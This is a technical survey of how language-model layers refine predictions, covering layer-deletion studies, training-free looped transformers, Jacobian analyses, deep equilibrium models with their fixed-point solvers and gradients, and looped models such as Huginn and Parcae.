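Language models tolerate the removal or reordering of layers much as ResNets do. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, deleting the first layer did serious harm, but deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, without retraining, in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. Csordás and colleagues add that the middle layers tolerate these changes best, but that mathematical performance consistently suffers. In one study they cite, removing half the layers hardly affected scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge but did harm mathematical performance.

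Robustness of this kind has two possible causes. One is that the layers act independently. If one layer adds u to the stream, another adds v, and neither reads what the other wrote, then swapping them changes nothing and deleting one loses only its own contribution. The other is iterative correction, where each step depends on the error that remains. If we skip one step of the gradient descent example with a multiplier of 0.85, every later correction in that direction becomes about 18% larger, which partly makes up for the missing step. To tell the two cases apart, we have to see how later layers respond when an earlier one is removed.

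Csordás and colleagues measured this. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later outputs considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, although the second-half layers mattered just as much for the final prediction. The later layers therefore seem to make mostly independent adjustments to the prediction, with little error correction between them. (Very slow convergence would also produce small responses, so the measurement does not exclude it.)

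Lad and colleagues hypothesize that inference has four stages. Unlike the stages of a ResNet, these are not marked in the architecture. In "detokenization", the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into representations that depend on context. In "feature engineering", the next layers iteratively refine features of the task and the things mentioned in the text. "Prediction ensembling" begins around the middle, where the states start to align with the output vocabulary. In "residual sharpening", the last layer removes features that are no longer needed and add noise to the prediction.

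Lad and colleagues see refinement of features before the middle of the network, while Csordás and colleagues see refinement of the next-token prediction after it. The second claim has more direct support. Csordás and colleagues also measured the angle between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. For most of the first half, the two pointed in partly opposite directions, which suggests that these layers erase or replace existing content. Around the middle, they began to point in partly the same direction, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already there. The measure is rough because a layer that erases one feature and writes another outputs a single vector that combines both changes.

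### How much depth a hard problem uses

If layers build on one another's results, a problem with more steps should need more layers. In one of several tests of this, Csordás and colleagues replaced a single token's state at a chosen layer with an uninformative average, to find out how deep into the network the model still needed that token. On an arithmetic problem, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B needed all the tokens until about the middle of the network, including those for later steps. A model that worked through the steps in successive layers would need the tokens for later steps at deeper layers than those for earlier steps.

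They also computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens:

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l. With 20 examples per level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found similar results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers, but the proportion of layers they used stayed about the same. Neither harder tasks nor training for long written reasoning increased that proportion.

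The models may still be able to handle problems with many steps, because a model that writes out its reasoning can spread the steps over many tokens and use the same depth for each. Depth use is also not always fixed. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps used more layers, especially in a model that shared parameters between layers.

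A comparison by Csordás and colleagues supports refinement more directly. They trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model corresponded to one halfway through the large model. The researchers infer that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more, smaller steps. But the same pattern could arise if both models merely move from token-like states to prediction-like ones in the same order.

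The early layers of a language model compute new results instead of refining an existing estimate. The model depends on the first layer, and the results from the first half affect how it processes later tokens. Most layers in the second half adjust a prediction for the current token. The layers just before the middle are harder to classify, because the model still works when they are deleted, but later layers use their results.

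### Repeating the middle layers

If a deeper model follows the same path in smaller steps, depth resembles time in a differential equation. A pass through a few successive layers computes g(x) = x + F(x), where F(x) is the change the layers make to the state x. The forward Euler method approximates the solution of dx/dt = F(x) by repeatedly replacing x with x + ηF(x), where η is the step size. One pass through the layers is therefore an Euler step with η = 1, from the state at time 0 to an estimate of the state at time 1.

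Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, used this interpretation to repeat the middle layers of finished models without changing any weights. Running the layers K times in the ordinary way ends near time K, but the layers that follow learned to work with the state at time 1. Chen and colleagues instead took K steps of length 1/K:

x_next = x + (1/K)(g(x) − x)

This is the damped update from the first section with η = 1/K. The usual version of the method then averages the result with the output of one ordinary pass.

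Repeating layers without damping usually hurt performance. Running four middle layers of the smallest Qwen3 model four times in this way lowered its average benchmark score by 10.2 percentage points and raised its perplexity on one test from about 13 to 1,054. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports systematic degradation and attributes it to activations moving outside their normal range.

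Damped steps did much better. Taking three damped steps through four of the middle layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, from 57.14% to 59.79%. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 2.01 points. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points and 12 stayed within 0.3 points of the original score.

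The gains are probably smaller than these figures suggest. The main text describes a single recipe that was not tuned for individual combinations, but an appendix describes a search over about 720 combination-configuration pairs, and a table lists the best configuration for each combination. A fairer test, on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, fixed the layers and the method in advance. In that test, the largest gain from damped steps was 1.14 points, most gains were below 0.8, and the score on the hardest part of GPQA fell by 1.51 points.

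The differential equation explains only part of this. If F(x) = x and x starts at 1, the exact solution at time 1 is e, about 2.72.

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 2 |
| Two damped steps of length ½ | 2.25 |
| One fourth-order Runge–Kutta step | 2.71 |
| Two ordinary passes | 4 |
| Four ordinary passes | 16 |

Damping keeps the result close to 2, while repeated ordinary passes quickly move it far away. But the later layers of a network trained with one pass were trained to use 2, so a more accurate solution of the equation, which is closer to 2.72, is further from the state they learned to use.

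Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Runge–Kutta methods, which follow a smooth differential equation more accurately than Euler steps, scored 0.65 to 0.92 points lower than two damped steps on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues conclude that the layers do not behave like a smooth differential equation, but the same result would follow if the later layers were adapted to a single Euler step. In a tiny network they trained as an illustration, the error was 0.015 with one ordinary pass, 0.36 with two damped steps and 2.88 with two ordinary passes. It rose to 1.04 with eight damped steps and 335 with eight ordinary passes. Damped repetition therefore increased the error far less than ordinary repetition, but was still worse than a single pass. Why damped repetition sometimes improves a language model remains unexplained.

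Chen and colleagues also tried methods that speed up the search for a fixed point. None reliably beat damped steps, and the worst lost 18 points. The researchers take this as evidence that the middle layers are not a contraction. That may well be true, but benchmark scores cannot establish it, because they would also fall if the state converged quickly to a fixed point that the later layers could not use. Measuring the fixed-point error at each repetition would distinguish the two cases.

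*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) found less benefit than earlier work. Sukthanker and Cameron added a loop to Qwen3-8B without training, which increased the number of layer passes from 36 to 45. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on school mathematics and from 76.0% to 76.6% on competition problems, but neither change was statistically significant. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with a loop and compared each with an identically trained model without one. The loop raised the accuracy of the model with 0.8 billion parameters from 44.2% to 48.3%. It made no significant difference at 4 or 9 billion, although those models had ample room to improve on harder benchmarks. If the middle layers of the larger models were refining an estimate that another pass could improve, these experiments should have had a good chance of detecting it. Models that learn to loop during pretraining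 are different, and their loops can develop stages of their own.

### What the eigenvalues of trained layers show

The Jacobian of a trained layer could show what kind of step the layer takes. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They took the state of the last token in each of 1,000 text samples, passed it through each layer without the other tokens, and averaged the Jacobians. Attention therefore could not move information between tokens, so the measurements cover only the effect of a token's state on itself.

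About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians were in complex pairs. Because each pair implies a rotation, Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the models carry information through rotating patterns at every depth. Plain gradient descent cannot produce complex eigenvalues, as the first section explained, so this result might seem to rule out refinement by plain gradient descent.

By itself, however, the 98% figure is not very informative. A real n × n matrix of independent random numbers from a normal distribution has on average only about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4,096, the width of the Llama and OLMo models, that is about 51, so nearly 99% of the eigenvalues are complex. At 98%, the trained layers have slightly more real eigenvalues than such a random matrix. The residual connection doesn't change the count, because adding the identity matrix adds 1 to every eigenvalue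 and leaves its imaginary part unchanged. The count also doesn't measure how fast the state rotates. A pair of eigenvalues 1 ± 0.01i counts as complex but rotates the state by only about half a degree per step.

In a second, more useful measurement, Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 corresponding output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 near the start to 0.70 near the end, so the later layers look much more symmetric. Most of that symmetry comes from the residual connection. When they subtracted the identity, leaving only the correction that the layer adds, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth.

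Averaging cannot have created this asymmetry, because an average of symmetric matrices is symmetric. The corrections therefore fail the previous section's symmetry test, so they are not plain gradient steps on one function of the token's state. Attention and the MLP might still take separate gradient steps on different functions, or normalization might hide the symmetry.

The Jacobians also show disturbances collecting in a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all of Llama's layers to find how a disturbance at the first layer affects the last. By their measure, about seven of the 4,096 directions carried most of the effect. When they kept the eigenvalues but removed the part of each Jacobian that corresponds to the 4 in the matrix M of the first section, the number rose to about 45. In OLMo, the number fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so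 training produced much of the narrowing. Disturbances can collect in a few directions without the states converging. For example, repeatedly applying a matrix that triples one coordinate and divides another by ten turns almost every disturbance towards a single direction, along which it keeps growing.

### Gradual change without a fixed point

Evidence of gradual change cannot establish a fixed point, as a simple model shows. Suppose that each layer adds the same vector v to the stream, and that v raises the score of the correct token by 1 relative to its only competitor. If the two tokens start out equally likely, the logit lens (here without normalization) gives the correct token probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98 after zero to four layers. The prediction settles, and each correction becomes smaller relative to the growing stream. When there are many layers, deleting one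 barely changes the prediction, and swapping two changes nothing. Yet the update h → h + v has no fixed point. Normalizing before the readout would make the scores level off too, because the direction of the stream approaches that of v, but the stream would keep growing.

The only difference between this model and one that converges is repetition, and ordinary networks perform badly when their layers are repeated. The last block of the ResNet exploded, and the middle layers of the smallest Qwen3 model became nearly useless after four passes. Those layers may still have fixed points, but ones that repel nearby states or that later layers cannot use. Ordinary training does not favor useful fixed points, because the loss depends on the output after a single pass and not on where a second pass through any layer would send the state.

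## Deep equilibrium models and how their fixed points are computed

A deep equilibrium model computes its loss from the layer's fixed point, so training adjusts the layer to make that fixed point give good predictions. In the transformer version by Bai and colleagues, f is a single block. The model embeds the tokens to get x and starts every token's state z at zero. The block adds a linear projection of x to the queries, keys and values it computes from z, then applies attention, an MLP and normalization. A solver searches for a state z* that satisfies z* = f(z*; x) for all tokens at once. An output matrix and softmax then turn each token's vector in z* into probabilities for the next token.

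### Finding the fixed point

The simplest solver applies f repeatedly, but it can fail on problems that other methods solve easily. In the first section, gradient descent with step size 0.21 updated the steep variable by f(z) = 2.1 − 1.1z, whose fixed point is 1. Starting from 0, applying f repeatedly gives 2.1, −0.21 and 2.33, moving further from the fixed point at every step.

Root-finding methods look for a zero of g(z) = f(z; x) − z. Newton's method would multiply g by the inverse of its Jacobian, but that matrix is far too large to compute. In the language model of *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021), the state for one text sequence has about 110,000 numbers, so the Jacobian would have about 12 billion entries. Broyden's method keeps a cheap approximation B of the inverse and updates

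z_next = z − B g(z)

B starts as minus the identity, so the first step is the same as simple iteration. After each step, the method adjusts B so that B times the latest change in g equals the latest change in z. In the example, z went from 0 to 2.1 while g went from 2.1 to −2.31, so B becomes 2.1/(−4.41), or about −0.476. The next step gives z = 1 exactly.

Anderson acceleration keeps the last few states. It chooses weights that sum to 1 and make the weighted sum of their g values as small as possible, then takes the same weighted sum of their f values. In the example, the weights 0.524 and 0.476 make the two g values cancel, and the weighted average of f(0) = 2.1 and f(2.1) = −0.21 is again 1.

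A transformer block is nonlinear, so both methods need more steps on it and may fail. They also use memory to store past states or updates. The solver stops when the fixed-point error is small enough or it reaches a limit on evaluations of f. The number of iterations depends on the difficulty of the input as well as on the architecture (*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, 2026).

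### The gradient at a fixed point

Ordinary backpropagation works backwards through every step of a computation, so it has to store all the intermediate states. An equilibrium model can avoid this because the equation for z* does not involve the path that the solver took. Let θ stand for the parameters of f. Differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*; x) gives

dz*/dθ = J dz*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian of f at z*. Collecting terms gives

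dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

To get the gradient of the loss, we multiply this by v, the derivative of the loss with respect to z*. The program solves the linear fixed-point problem u = Jᵀu + v instead of inverting the matrix. The gradient is then uᵀ ∂f/∂θ.

For f(z) = az + 1 with trainable parameter a, the fixed point is z* = 1/(1 − a). Since ∂f/∂a = z* at the fixed point, the formula gives a gradient of z*/(1 − a). When a = 0.5, the fixed point is 2 and the gradient is 4. Backpropagating through ten steps of simple iteration from zero gives 3.96, but requires all the intermediate states, while the formula requires only the last one.

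| a | Factor 1/(1 − a) | Gradient of z* | Simple iterations to reach 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 459 |
| −0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 459 |

When a is close to 1, a tiny change in a moves the fixed point a long way, so the gradient explodes. When a is close to −1, simple iteration is just as slow, but the gradient stays small. Likewise, for a matrix J, (I − J)⁻¹ grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches 1, but an eigenvalue approaching −1 or any other point on the unit circle does not by itself cause this growth.

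The formula is correct only at a fixed point. If the solver stops early, the formula gives the gradient of neither the fixed point nor the output the solver returned. For example, with a = 0.9, ten steps of simple iteration reach 6.5 instead of 10. Applying the formula there gives 65, but the true gradient is 100 for the fixed point and 26 for the ten-step output.

The one-step gradient is an approximation that takes less computation because it replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with the identity. For a = 0.5, it gives 2 instead of 4, so the sign is right but the size is halved. With many dimensions, the direction can also be wrong.

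### The first equilibrium transformers

Bai and colleagues tested their equilibrium model in 2019 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. They compared it with Transformer-XL, a transformer that also attends to stored states from earlier text. With 110 million parameters each, the equilibrium model reached a perplexity of 23.2 and an 18-layer Transformer-XL reached 23.6 (lower is better). The equilibrium model used 3.7 GB of training memory, excluding word embeddings, compared with 9.0 GB for Transformer-XL, but it took about 2.8 times as long to train and about 1.8 times as long at inference.

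A comparison of smaller models is more informative about the value of solving for the fixed point, because both had tied weights. The equilibrium model reached a perplexity of 32.4, while a Transformer-XL that applied one layer 16 times reached 34.9. Bai and colleagues also found that after 12 epochs of training, deep stacks of the same attention layer tended to oscillate around the fixed point, whereas Broyden's method converged to it. Broyden's method took more steps as training went on.

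### How the equation can fail

Computing a fixed point of f(z; x) = ReLU(wz + x), where z is a single number, can go wrong in several ways. If w = 2 and x = −1, the function has two fixed points, 0 and 1. Simple iteration goes to 0 from any start below 1 and grows without limit from any start above 1. If w = 2 and x = 1, there is no fixed point, because the output is always larger than z. If w = −3 and x = 4, the only fixed point is 1, but simple iteration from 0 alternates between 4 and 0 forever.

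A block that ends with normalization has at least one fixed point, because its outputs stay within a ball and, by Brouwer's theorem, any continuous function from a ball to itself has a fixed point. That fixed point may not be unique, and a solver may not find it. When Bai and colleagues moved the normalization from the end of the block to the inputs of the sublayers in their 2021 experiments, the solver began to diverge after about 25,000 training steps.

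Even a model that trains well may need many evaluations. The 2021 language model reached a perplexity of 24.0 with 30 evaluations of f, but stopping the same model after 12 raised its perplexity to 29.2. Training with fewer than 20 evaluations often diverged because the gradients were too inaccurate.

### Guarantees and their costs

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, guarantee exactly one fixed point by restricting the weights. Their layer is f(z; x) = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is ReLU or a similar function. In one dimension the condition is w < 1, which makes the line wz + x rise more slowly than z, so that the two cross only once. For a matrix, the eigenvalues of the symmetric part (W + Wᵀ)/2 must all be at most 1 − m for some positive m. Winston and Kolter build this condition into the weights by writing

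W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

and training A and B freely. The term B − Bᵀ cancels out of the symmetric part, so the layer can still rotate the state strongly.

The case w = −3 satisfies the condition, so a unique fixed point does not ensure that simple iteration converges. Damping inside the ReLU makes the iteration converge. With a damping factor of 0.2, the state goes from 0 to 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) notes that solvers of this family converge linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

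The guarantee does not cover self-attention, which is not a fixed matrix followed by a simple function. Networks that have the guarantee can also need more parameters to reach similar accuracy. In a comparison by McCallum and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a monotone network with 854,000 parameters classified 82.0% of images correctly, while an unrestricted equilibrium model reached 82.2% with 170,000.

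Jacobian regularization works with any block but does not guarantee convergence. Bai and colleagues added a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared entries of J, which they estimated with one random vector. The square root of this sum is never smaller than the spectral radius of J, so lowering it tends to speed up convergence. With the penalty, the language model needed only 12 evaluations, and its training time fell from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of Transformer-XL, but its perplexity rose from 24.0 to 24.9. In a one-dimensional test, models with and without the penalty learned almost the same function from x to z*, but the penalized ones reached z* in fewer steps. The task therefore does not require the equation to be as hard to solve as it is without the penalty.

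Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, rebuilt an image classifier so that f can stretch the difference between two states by at most a known factor, L. If L is below 1, f is a contraction and simple iteration must converge. With L = 0.03, each application of f removes at least 97% of the remaining distance to the fixed point, so the model hardly iterates. It needed two evaluations instead of 18 and trained 4.75 times as fast, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.2% to 90.5%.

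Their changes also suggest why a transformer block is hard to constrain in this way. A residual connection passes on every difference between two states at full size, and normalization can magnify differences when it divides by a small standard deviation. In a version with L = 1.0, restoring standard normalization removed the entire speed-up. Restoring ordinary residual connections brought accuracy back to 93.4% but cut the speed-up from 3.3× to 1.4×.

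McCallum and colleagues instead removed the error in the gradient. Their reversible model keeps two states, y and z:

y_next = (1 − β)y + βf(z; x)

z_next = (1 − β)z + βf(y_next; x)

Rearranging the second equation recovers the old z from the new pair, and the first equation then gives the old y. Backpropagation can therefore reconstruct the states instead of storing them, and it yields the exact gradient of the steps the model ran. In the example with a = 0.9, that gradient is 26. Each reconstruction divides by 1 − β, which at β = 0.9 multiplies rounding errors by about ten, so McCallum and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic for the additions.

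| Model on WikiText-103 | Parameters | Evaluations of f | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers | 110M | – | 24.1 |
| Equilibrium model | 98M | 30 | 24.0 |
| The same, stopped early | 98M | 12 | 29.2 |
| With Jacobian regularization | 98M | 12 | 24.9 |
| Reversible | 94M | 12 | 23.2 |
| Reversible | 94M | 2 | 27.3 |

The reversible model has the best perplexity in the table, but this is weak evidence that fixed points are useful. The proof that the model converges assumes that f is a contraction, and its gradient is exact whether or not the state has converged, as in a looped transformer trained with a set number of steps.

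Another approach keeps the equilibrium model unchanged and trains a second network to imitate its solver. In *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models*, Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) recorded the successive states of Anderson acceleration and trained the new network to predict the last state from any of them. They report accuracy 2 to 20 times better than that of ordinary equilibrium models limited to the same few steps. The network's output is only a prediction of the fixed point, but evaluating the original f once would give its fixed-point error.

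### Path independence

Running the solver for longer may not improve the answer if the final state depends on where the solver starts. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a model path independent on an input if it reaches the same long-run behaviour from every starting state. The update z → (z + 1)/2 is path independent because it always converges to 1, but z → ReLU(2z − 1) is not.

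To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues solve for each of several inputs twice, first starting from zero and then from the solution for a different input. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two solutions for each input, so a score of 1 means that each pair points in the same direction.

They trained networks to find paths through 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on larger ones. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 was always correct, while one with a score of 0.32 was correct 87% of the time. When they searched for starting states that would mislead the networks, the first network's accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's fell to zero. Across many networks, those with higher scores gained more from extra iterations on problems harder than the training examples.

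Anil and colleagues also tested whether path independence causes the improvement. They retrained 12 networks to determine, for each bit in a sequence, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Starting half of the training examples from random states, or varying the number of iterations, raised both the path-independence scores and the accuracy. Penalizing agreement between solutions from different starts lowered both. This supports a causal link, but the penalty also directly discourages consistent answers, so it may reduce accuracy for that reason alone.

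Path independence does not require convergence to a fixed point. One maze network had a path-independence score of 0.99 and an accuracy of 99.98%, yet its state settled into a cycle. The answer can remain constant during such a cycle if the decoder's output does not depend on the parts of the state that keep changing. A high score also does not ensure a correct answer, because a network can reach the same wrong state from every starting point.

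### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, put an equilibrium model on top of an ordinary transformer. The transformer, which they call the backbone, proposes an output vector for each token. Write y₀ for all these vectors together. A smaller attractor module of one or two layers then refines them by the update

y_next = f(y + y₀)

Anderson acceleration starts from y₀ and stops when the fixed-point error is below 0.015–0.03% of the state's norm, or after 32 or 64 evaluations, depending on the model. The matrix that embeds the tokens also decodes the result into next-token probabilities. During text generation, a new token does not change the equations for earlier tokens, because tokens do not attend to later ones.

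In tests with a 60-million-parameter version, the full design used the proposal y₀ both as the solver's starting point and as an input at every step. It reached a perplexity of 34.1, and the solver converged for 99.7% of tokens. Starting the solver from zero raised perplexity to 43.9 and lowered convergence to 71%. When y₀ served only as the starting point, perplexity was 51.9 and only 12% of tokens converged.

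The table compares the larger models with ordinary transformers and with Parcae, a looped language model. It reports validation perplexity, perplexity on Lambada (a test of predicting words from long passages), and CORE (an average over several benchmarks).

| Model | Layers | Validation perplexity | Lambada perplexity | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 770M | 18 | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.4 |
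| Parcae, 770M | 18, of which 6 repeat | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.1 |
| Attractor Model, 770M | 37, of which 2 repeat | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.8 |
| Transformer, 1.3B | – | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.5 |

The 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as many tokens as the 770-million-parameter Attractor Model. The Attractor Model still beat it on Lambada and CORE, but not on validation perplexity. The Attractor Model also used 25–31% less training computation than Parcae.

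The difference in layer counts makes it hard to attribute the gain to the solver. All three 770M models have the same width, so 37 layers contain about twice as many weights as 18. The totals can match only if the other two models have many of their parameters elsewhere, such as in embedding tables. A deeper ordinary transformer might therefore achieve some of the same gain. The most direct test would be to train the backbone's 35 layers without a solver.

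Such a test is even more necessary because the trained models gain little from the solver. Decoding y₀ directly gives nearly the same quality as decoding the fixed point, and one iteration is enough to reach the best results. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. In their explanation, the backbone's proposal and the fixed point lie in the same space, so training moves the proposal towards the state that the solver would find. If so, the fixed-point equation helps during training, but iterating does not improve the trained language model's answers.

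The solver plays a larger part in their puzzle experiments, which have no backbone. They replaced the inner loop of a tiny recursive model, a network that repeatedly updates a draft answer. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples per task, the new version solved 91.4% of hard Sudoku puzzles and 93.1% of hard mazes, while the original solved none of either. At 7 million parameters the original did better, solving 74.7% of the Sudoku puzzles and 85.3% of the mazes, compared with 54.3% and 46.7% for the new version.

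### When a finite loop approximates the fixed point

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also relate looped transformers to equilibrium models. Suppose that f maps some ball of states into itself and is a contraction there with a factor L below 1. If a loop starts inside the ball, the contraction bound from the first section applies, so after T loops the distance to the fixed point y* satisfies

‖y_T − y*‖ ≤ Lᵀ‖y₀ − y*‖

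where the superscript T is a power. Eight loops leave at most 0.4% of the initial error if L = 0.5, but the bound allows 43% if L = 0.9 and 92% if L = 0.99.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad acknowledge that a trained transformer block need not satisfy the assumption. They report that the norm of the Jacobian at the fixed point was generally below 1 in their experiments. This implies contraction near the fixed point, but it does not show that the starting state is near enough for this to apply. A spectral radius below 1 would be a weaker condition, because errors can then grow before they shrink, as they did under the matrix M in the first section.

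They argue that equilibrium training itself keeps f a contraction. As an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, the factor (I − J)⁻¹ makes the gradient explode, which in their view stops training from crossing into the unstable region. But an eigenvalue can pass −1 while the gradient stays small, as the table for f(z) = az + 1 shows, and a complex pair can also leave the stable region without approaching 1. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad reply that for complex pairs the one-step gradient prevents the crossing, because the series I + J + J² + … diverges. However, the one-step gradient keeps only the first term of that series, the identity, which never diverges. They trained their 140M and 370M language models with this gradient, so an exploding gradient cannot explain why those models were stable.

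## Looped transformers and what makes the loop settle

A looped transformer has no solver, so nothing forces its final state to be a fixed point. In some looped models the state approaches one, while in others it keeps changing, depending on how the input enters the loop, where the model normalizes its state, and how training sets the number of iterations.

### From Universal Transformers to Parcae

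Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, the first weight-tied transformer, in 2018. It repeats all its layers and predicts when each token can stop. Many later models repeat only the middle layers. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, describe this design in three parts:

e = prelude(tokens)

h_next = block(h, e), repeated T times

prediction = coda(h)

The prelude layers run once and produce the encoded input e. The block updates the state h, and the coda layers turn the final state into next-token predictions.

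The table compares four looped language models that Blayney and colleagues measured. The last column refers to normalization of the residual stream itself, not of a sublayer's input or output.

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Loops in training | Input injection | Stream normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | Yes | After every sublayer |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | After each loop |
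| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 on average | Yes | No |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 on average | Yes | No |

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was a looped model from the start of training. ByteDance's Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers. McLeish and colleagues made the retrofitted model by adding a loop to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter Llama and training it further.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) compared loop placements in models with up to 1 billion parameters. For a given number of parameters, repeating the whole stack usually gave the best predictions. When training computation was limited, repeating only the middle layers worked better. Adding loops helped less and less, and some of the smallest models became worse or unstable at 32 loops. Small weight adjustments specific to each loop improved the results, especially with many loops.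 With these adjustments, the model no longer repeats one function, so it has no single fixed-point equation.

### The starting state and the number of loops

Ouro starts its loop from the token embeddings. The other three models start from random numbers, which encourages the path independence described in the previous section. They can start this way because the input enters again at every iteration. Some looped models add the embedded input e to the state h. Huginn concatenates the two vectors and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, which gives W₁h + W₂e.

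If a model always ran eight loops in training, its state after the seventh would only have to be useful for exactly one more loop. Designers therefore often draw the number of loops at random. Huginn, according to *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), draws ξ from a normal distribution with standard deviation ½, then draws a whole number K from a Poisson distribution with mean e^ξ, and runs K + 1 loops. With an average of 32 loops, it occasionally runs more than 70.

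Huginn's training randomly draws one number of loops for a whole group of sequences, while Parcae's draws a separate number for each sequence. In a Parcae model with 350 million parameters, separate draws lowered perplexity after a single loop from 168 to 17.9. They lowered perplexity after 16 loops only from 10.24 to 10.11.

To save memory, training usually backpropagates through only the last few loops. If the states are close to a stable fixed point, this gives approximately the equilibrium gradient of the previous section, with the series I + J + J² + … cut off after a few terms. Huang and colleagues found that this shortcut also helps the model settle. They trained models with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% in models trained with full backpropagation, but by at most 2% in those trained by backpropagating through only the last two loops.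 A plausible reason is that full backpropagation trains the early loops to produce states that suit a fixed number of later loops, while the shortcut trains the block to improve whatever state it receives. Stable perplexity is only indirect evidence of a fixed point, since parts of the state could keep changing without affecting the coda's output.

### Parcae's stability analysis

Looped models have often broken down in training because the state grew explosively. To find out why, Prairie and colleagues write the update as

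h_next = Ah + Be + R(h, e)

where R is everything that attention and the MLP add. If the block receives W₁h + W₂e, its residual connections carry that sum past the sublayers unchanged, so A = W₁ and B = W₂. If the model simply adds e to h, A and B are both the identity matrix.

The equation is exact, but the analysis then drops R. From a starting state h₀, the remaining linear update gives after t loops

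Aᵗh₀ + (I + A + A² + … + Aᵗ⁻¹)Be.

If the spectral radius of A is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the sum in brackets converges to (I − A)⁻¹, so every starting state converges to (I − A)⁻¹Be. If the spectral radius is above 1, almost every starting state grows without limit. The table shows the scalar case with Be = 1 and a starting state of zero.

| A | After 8 loops | After 32 loops | Limit |
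|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.70 | 9.66 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 32 | None |
| 1.1 | 11.4 | 201 | None |

Simple addition corresponds to A = 1, and a freely trained W₁ could take any value. Parcae makes A a diagonal matrix with entries exp(−Δ exp(a)), where Δ is positive and training adjusts both Δ and a, so every entry lies between 0 and 1. Parcae also normalizes e, which prevented sudden jumps in the loss late in training.

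Prairie and colleagues compared three designs at learning rates of 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0008 and 0.001. The baseline, a looped model like Huginn but without normalization of the residual stream, trained successfully only at the lowest rate. With that normalization added, it trained at the two lowest rates, and Parcae trained at all five. The spectral radius of A reached 1 or more in the baseline's failed runs and stayed below 1 in its successful run.

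A large A could be a symptom of failing training as well as its cause. An experiment by Prairie and colleagues is better evidence that it is a cause. When they trained a model with 140 million parameters, training diverged without the constraint on A and succeeded with it.

Blayney and colleagues replaced A in a small Parcae model with a single fixed number. When that number was 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose when the model ran more loops than it had in training. At 0.25, the state and perplexity both remained stable.

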